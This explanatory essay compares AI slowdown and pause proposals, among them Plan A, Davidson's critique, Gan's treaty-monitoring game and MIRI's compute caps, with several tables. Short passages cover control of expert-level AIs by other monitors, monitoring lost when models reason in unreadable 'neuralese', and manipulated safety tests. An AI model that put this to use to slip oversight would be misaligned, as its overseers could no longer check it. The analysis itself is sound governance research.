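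The AI Futures Project replies that the advantage would still be available in an emergency, since American companies could move their chips back to research if China was about to overtake them. It puts the current American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and algorithms. A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore last about a year at most. By the calculation above, minimum shares would use up ten months of that year, mostly before the greatest danger.

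Model security could matter more than the length of the delay. If China can steal a new American model soon after it is finished, the United States gains little by rushing to build it. A slowdown that gave American companies time to protect their models might even increase their lead when it matters most. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres.

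Some critics want limits that never rise. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, and that some safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. A temporary limit that became permanent would be a serious loss for people who expect AI to bring great medical or economic benefits.

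The proposals differ in how likely they are to make a limit permanent. A fixed share of growing compute lets capability research keep growing, and a waiting period eventually ends unless an agency keeps extending it. A safety condition can block progress indefinitely if nobody knows how to meet it, which may be what its supporters want if the danger is real. An expiry date would force legislators to decide again, but it would again risk lifting the limit suddenly. The law could avoid this by raising the limit gradually if legislators did not renew it.

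### The proposals compared

The pause is absent from the table because it contains no rule for the next step.

| Condition for the next step | Who decides | Size of step | How reversible | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date: compute limit rises daily | Legislators set the schedule, and experts adjust it | About 0.4% a day at 4x a year | Limit can fall, but trained models remain | Rises even if safety falls behind |
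| Date: Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | Congress, with an agency able to extend it | Any advance the new model makes possible | Wait can be longer for later models | Companies split large advances into small ones |
| Date: nine-month lag from the AI Futures Project | Government, with auditors checking use | Whatever models could do nine months earlier | Easy to lengthen or shorten | Disputes over what counts as AI research |
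| Capability: OpenAI's evolving limit | Not settled | Not settled | Limit can change, but released models remain | Unreliable measure and no enforcement |
| Capability: threshold for automated research from Fist and colleagues | Government | Depends on the incentives | Incentives can change | Companies cross it unnoticed or ignore weak incentives |
| Capability: minimum shares from the AI Futures Project | Government, with auditors checking compute | Any change in the shares | Very easy, since companies keep the chips | Most of the delay comes too early |
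| Safety: company scaling policies and safety cases | The company | Usually one training run or model | Company can stop, or weaken its own rule | Competition outweighs the commitment |
| Safety: capability thresholds in Amodei's law | A qualified agency | Up to the next threshold | Agency can block training or internal use | Thresholds too vague, or tests manipulated |
| Risk: cap of about 1% a month from the AI Futures Project | Government, using independent assessors | Any advance that stays under the cap | Company must reduce its risk if estimates rise | Wrong or politically biased estimates |

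## Proposals for an international pause and restart

A country that slows its own AI companies may only let a rival that cares less about safety get ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tests this by adding a second country to the takeoff model described earlier. The second country starts six months behind, never slows down, and learns about safety half as fast.

If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe somewhere is 80%. A monthly risk ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own development from 75% to 65%, and a lag on the models used for research lowers it to 68%. But the ceiling raises the global risk to 97% and the lag raises it to 87%, because both slow the leader at the most dangerous stage and give the rival time to catch up. Fixed shares of compute, with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety, lower the global risk to 41% by spreading the delay more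 evenly. This partly reverses the earlier ranking, in which a lag looked better than minimum shares because its delay came at the end.

Those figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes. If the rival goes on to finish too, the fixed shares still leave a risk of 86%. A pause by both countries can also last longer than one by the leader alone, which can stop for only 12 months before the rival overtakes it. If both stop for 24 months, the global risk falls to 7%, but it is 79% if the slower country later finishes its own development with its weaker safety research.

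### Plan A's schedule

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's announcement describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries scale up slowly and disclose everything except their models' weights (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

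| Period | Main limits | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| From 2029 | New training stops while existing models keep running | Both governments know where nearly all AI chips are and can inspect their use |
| Early 2030s to about 2035 | A ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together, and bans on some algorithms | The next level appears safe |
| About 2035 to 2040 | Capability stays at the level of top human experts, and compute grows more slowly | Very strong evidence that AI systems are aligned |
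| From about 2040 | Aligned AI helps enforce the agreement | An alignment method that will work for superintelligence |

The first stage depends on counting chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. They would then move the chips into licensed data centres that both sides could audit. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

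Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would then resume training under the shared ceiling. They would have to publish their research, and a consortium of governments would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use. Progress would come mainly from more compute, because the agreement would hold back software improvements.

Compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, slightly faster than the fourfold growth in the earlier examples. From 2034 it would grow between 1.3-fold and twofold a year. The governments would slow it through cap-and-trade, fixing the total and letting companies trade permits within it. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, adds that governments would auction the permits for new automation capacity. The aim is to stop any economy from more than doubling in a year, a limit still far above the growth rate any major economy has ever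 reached.

At the pause in the mid-2030s, developers would have AI as good as the best human experts and could run millions or billions of copies. The governments would confine these systems to secure data centres and have other AIs and people monitor them, an approach called control, which does not assume that the systems are aligned. The systems would work on alignment, starting with ways to make themselves trustworthy enough to do the rest of the research.

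Two safety conditions must be met before anyone builds superintelligence. First, governments must be very confident that the expert-level systems are fully aligned. Governments would then give those systems final authority over a few matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons, so that no leader could break the agreement by force. Human leaders would still make ordinary policy. Second, the aligned systems must have a method for aligning systems much more capable than themselves. In the scenario, both conditions are met around 2040, but Astral Codex Ten recommends waiting until 2100 if the aligned systems say they need that long. If nobody solves alignment, the pause can continue indefinitely.

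The restart is meant to depend on safety rather than a date, but the plan's authors doubt that governments could wait for long. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years after it took effect. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might produce a dangerous system in a little over ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also keep shrinking the facility that governments have to find. One author estimated a chance of around 10% that a secret project would reach expert level undetected by 2040, and a chance of around 50% that the agreement would dissolve or seriously degrade by then.

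The authors think there is a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt anything like Plan A. Kokotajlo estimates that the plan would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. In the scenario, little of importance happens before the deal with China, which Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 he now regrets. He thinks China would be more likely to agree if the United States had already put a good version of the rules into effect at home.

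The ceiling also requires agreement on what is safe. In the scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data, and other countries have to decide quickly whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that governments would want a procedure for settling such disputes without destroying each other's data centres, and that the plan doesn't appear to provide one.

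### What a breakdown would release

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that Plan A could make an uncontrolled takeoff much worse if the agreement failed. He compares the new data centres to dry tinder. Under the plan, software progress stops just before AI research could accelerate itself, but the compute that would drive the acceleration keeps accumulating.

Davidson estimates that total compute grows about 100-fold by the start of 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes takeoff about five times as fast. If the plan broke down in 2033, takeoff would therefore be about 25 (5²) times as fast as it would have been without the plan. If it broke down in 2040, takeoff would be roughly 600 (5⁴) times as fast.

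These results depend heavily on the factor of five. The 2026 estimate described earlier for a tenfold cut in compute had an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The table applies that range to Davidson's argument, assuming a takeoff that would otherwise last one year.

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | Takeoff after a breakdown in 2033 | Takeoff after a breakdown in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5x | 30 days | 2.4 days |
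| 5x | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8x | 6 days | 2 hours |
| 5x, but 5% of the original year cannot be shortened | 32 days | 19 days |

The last row reflects an objection from a commenter on Forethought's analysis, who pointed out that some work takes time no matter how many chips are available. If researchers must wait a week for an experiment's result, more compute does not shorten the wait. Even if such waits made up only 5% of the original takeoff, they would last 18 days. The figure of 600 also assumes that the effect of one tenfold increase repeats four times. Takeoff in one day is therefore an extreme estimate, but a takeoff of a few weeks would still leave governments very little time to respond.

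More projects would also be able to start a takeoff. As chips spread through the 2030s, companies and countries that had no chance in 2030 would acquire enough compute to try. Each would gain a further advantage as soon as it used algorithms that had been published but forbidden. A government that feared a rival was about to break the agreement would have a reason to break it first.

Whether this makes Plan A a bad idea depends on how dangerous AI development would be without it. Davidson notes that if an ordinary takeoff is 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster one cannot be much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a rapid takeoff, and the risk of extinction without the plan was only 10%, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avoid. He also worries that the plan would strengthen China before a possible race, by giving it access to American algorithms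 and letting it nearly catch up in compute.

### Destroying the new compute

Plan A proposes making the new compute easy to destroy, under an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada, within America's. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If one country broke the agreement, the other would withhold the messages and destroy the data centres within its reach.

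Kokotajlo accepts the basis of Davidson's objection. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, later in July, he said that if the deal broke down, a race might start with ten or a hundred times as much compute, and that destroying the new data centres should return the world to roughly its position before the deal. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, sets stricter terms in a supplement to the plan. He thinks the data centres are worth building only if fast scaling has large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify how chips are used, and governments can count on the data centres being destroyed if the agreement fails.

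Davidson doubts the last two of these. Detecting a violation might take days, and with so much compute a few days could be too long. Destroying the data centres might also take days if the violator defended them. A third power would complicate matters. If some of Europe's data centres were in places only the United States could reach and the rest were in places only China could reach, neither country could stop Europe alone.

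His greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it knows the other would retaliate. The same logic would discourage a country from destroying its rival's data centres, since it would lose its own. The agreement depends on leaders being willing to destroy them anyway, despite enormous losses to their own citizens.

China might also lose ground by enforcing the deal. In the scenario, by 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's active compute and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, safe from destruction. These are divided in proportion to each country's compute before the deal, so the United States has 80% of them and China has 8%. If China enforced the deal, its compute would fall from about half that of the United States to a tenth.

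Factories and robots could soon rebuild any data centres that were destroyed, so Plan A would concentrate the factories and robots in special economic zones that the other side could also destroy. By the late 2030s these zones would account for most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that governments might eventually have to let highly reliable AI systems carry out the threatened destruction without human approval, but that would give AI great power before anyone had shown that it was aligned.

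Even if the destruction succeeded, it would only return compute to its old level. Developers would still know the algorithms they had published since 2030, and might still have expert-level models to help with research. The first race after the deal broke down would therefore start from a more advanced position than the race the deal had prevented.

### Holding hardware still and letting software advance

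Davidson would prefer that governments instead begin by stopping the construction of chip factories and AI data centres, while capability rises slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, developers would have little unused compute. The earlier calculation for a constant stock of chips gave a similar result, with a smaller jump after a limit ends and a longer-lasting delay.

The main disadvantage is that software progress may be less safe. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable language, but a fixed amount gives them more reason to use smaller, more efficient models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. Developers would then lose an easy way to monitor their models, as discussed in the case of GPT-6 Astra. Davidson thinks researchers will have to learn to align such systems eventually, but Plan A would let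 them do so with help from more capable AI.

Software also leaks more easily than hardware. A secret project can obtain an improved algorithm, but it cannot use a hundredfold increase in chips at an inspected site. Davidson would favour algorithms that work well only with large amounts of compute, and would design them together with specialised chips to make them much less useful elsewhere. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms depend heavily on scale, although most of the evidence comes from small models.

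Davidson's strongest reason for starting with software is that governments could change course. If they found they could not align neuralese models, they could allow more chips and wait for factories to produce them. If they started with hardware and found that verification did not work, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that had become extremely valuable. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall, but the difficulty of reversing hardware growth is a good argument for delaying it.

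A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a similar "Plan A*", which would restrict compute heavily and let algorithms improve slowly without trying to stop them. The commenter thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. That estimate holds only if algorithmic progress depends strongly on compute. If efficiency kept growing at the threefold annual rate cited earlier, a fixed stock of chips would be 14 million times as effective after 15 years.

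Another commenter wanted governments to restrict publication of new algorithms, fearing that someone would discover one efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. A member of the project replied that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge risks and safety cases. Publishing every algorithm helps inspectors notice dangerous ones, but it also makes it harder to keep the software overhang small, because everyone will have the algorithms if the agreement ends.

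### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

Gan explains how growing compute can undermine a pause even while both countries obey it. In his main example, the leader stops at the Automated Coder and the follower stops six months short of it. Both stay at those levels for up to 36 months and continue safety research. The United States fits the role of leader and China fits the role of follower, though Gan does not name them in the model.

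The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower runs out of things to learn as it gets closer, and has to rely on its own slower research. In the simplest version of the model, the time it needs to catch up is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research. A 6-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that δ is about 0.13 and u is about 3.9.

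During a pause, the follower's compute keeps growing, so its research would go faster if it secretly resumed. After two years of growth at 4x a year, the follower has 16 times as much compute. Gan assumes this makes research four times as fast, which reduces u to about 1 and the catch-up time to about five months. His full simulation, in which progress also accelerates during the catch-up, gives 5.74 months. The capability gap has not changed, but the leader has less than half as long to respond to a breach.

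Less time means that governments need more monitoring. Gan gives mutual cooperation a value of 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. If the other country discovers the advance in time, it resumes its own development and the result is a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. If monitoring would uncover a breach at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The required rate is therefore:

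m = 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, in the same units as the values above. A country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept a reduction of at most 1.5.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
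| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating but would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

The agreement lasts longer if both countries also promise to do the same amount of safety research and can verify it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this reduces the probability of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the example lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating to about 2.6. Both countries then have less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. They can tolerate a catch-up time as short as 5.44 months, so cooperation lasts 25.5 months.

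If monitoring costs half as much as in the main example, they can tolerate a catch-up time of 3.45 months. Gan gives a date of 31.8 months for this case, but the agreement does not fail then. At that point, only 4.2 months of the pause remain, which is as long as the follower would need to catch up. A secret advance that began later could not succeed before the scheduled restart, so this version of the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much as in the main example, no agreement is possible.

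These dates describe incentives and don't guarantee security. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Governments would also need time to respond after detecting cheating. If restarting development takes one month, cooperation lasts 14.8 months instead of 18.9. If it takes two months, cooperation lasts 10.9 months.

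The threat to resume development must also be believable. In Gan's example, racing is bad but better than waiting while a rival advances, which has a value of 0.6. If a race carried the 80% risk from his takeoff model, the leader would at first prefer waiting to racing, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be less dangerous and the threat would become believable, but cooperation would still end by month 10.4. Plan A's threat is harder to make believable because governments would have to destroy their rival's compute and accept the loss of their own.

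One feature of Plan A would move Gan's dates later, and another would move them earlier. The first is that compute would grow much more slowly than fourfold a year during the plan's pause from 2035 to 2040. In the simple formula above, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 6.89 once compute has grown about sevenfold. That would take 17 months at 4x a year, close to Gan's 18.9, but nearly three years at 2x a year and more than seven at 1.3x. For cooperation to last all five years, compute could grow by no more than about 1.5x a year.

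But Plan A would also make the two countries more alike. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to start unless monitoring became much cheaper. Between countries with equal compute and capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead. In Gan's example, cooperation is never possible if a lead becomes decisive after six months of normal progress, but it lasts 12.4 months if that takes 12 months. Openness and shared growth might persuade China to join, but they would also give each side less warning.

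Gan chose the values in the game for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast for any real treaty. The more reliable finding is that a long pause needs slower growth in compute, cheaper monitoring or a larger benefit from cooperating. Negotiators could write all three into an agreement.

### MIRI's thresholds

The agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed in 2025 would stop AI development much earlier than Plan A would. Plan A allows AI to reach expert level before its main pause, whereas MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs would keep new models well below today's frontier.

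The cap would leave a very large overhang on the first day, since the largest training runs so far have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a company with that many could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour to an hour at realistic efficiency. The overhang would grow if companies kept adding chips to run existing models for customers. A cap on training alone would therefore leave much the same hardware overhang as Plan A. Only a limit on chip production, or on the number of chips in use, would prevent it.

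The software overhang should be smaller, because the agreement would restrict the research that produces it. The same restriction would make the thresholds easier to maintain. If the restriction slowed algorithmic progress from 3x to 1.3x a year, governments would have to lower the cap only to about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP after three years, instead of the 3.7 × 10²² calculated earlier.

If governments lifted the ban by doubling the compute cap every three months, training runs would return to 10²⁶ FLOP after about 20 months. Governments would also need to test models after each increase, because a schedule in FLOP, unlike the shared ceiling in Plan A, would not show how capable each new model was. MIRI's researchers do not expect more compute to solve alignment and would probably want to see a new method before the first increase.

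### Chips that cannot train

The "hardwired pause" of October 2026 relies on inference-only chips, which can run finished models but cannot train new ones. Hospitals and businesses could keep using AI, and the supply of these chips could keep growing. Plan A would need a related technology for its first stage. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo encouraged engineers to develop kits that would restrict existing data centres to inference.

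The overhang is as large as the stock of chips if a government can remove the kit that blocks training, but much smaller if the chips are physically unable to train. Suppose all new chips are inference-only and total compute grows fourfold a year for five years. A developer that broke the agreement would then have about a thousand times as much compute for running models, but no more for training than it had at the start.

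With the extra inference, the developer could still run a thousand times as many copies of an existing model and have them do AI research or write training data. This is the older kind of overhang that Muehlhauser and Bostrom described. But research also needs experiments, which require training. In the AI Futures Model, even unlimited coding labour raises research effort only about fifteenfold. The danger would be greater if the frozen models were already at expert level, because they might also choose much better experiments.

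Governments could restart from a hardwired pause only as quickly as factories made new training chips. Production would raise the compute limit in steps even without an official schedule, and inspectors could monitor it. Factories that already made inference chips could probably switch to training chips faster than new factories could be built, so the wait for new chips might not slow a determined government by more than a year or two. Older training chips would also have to be retired or kept under inspection, since they would become very valuable if the agreement failed.

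| Proposal | What grows during the limit | Overhang if the agreement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chips, and published algorithms that nobody may use | About 100 times the original compute by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040, unless governments destroy it |
| Davidson's alternative | Permitted software | Little spare compute, but better algorithms that may have leaked |
| MIRI's agreement | Chips for existing models, unless governments also limit production | Over 100 times the permitted training compute at once, with fewer new algorithms |
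| Hardwired pause | Inference-only chips | Many more copies of existing models, but little extra training until factories change production |
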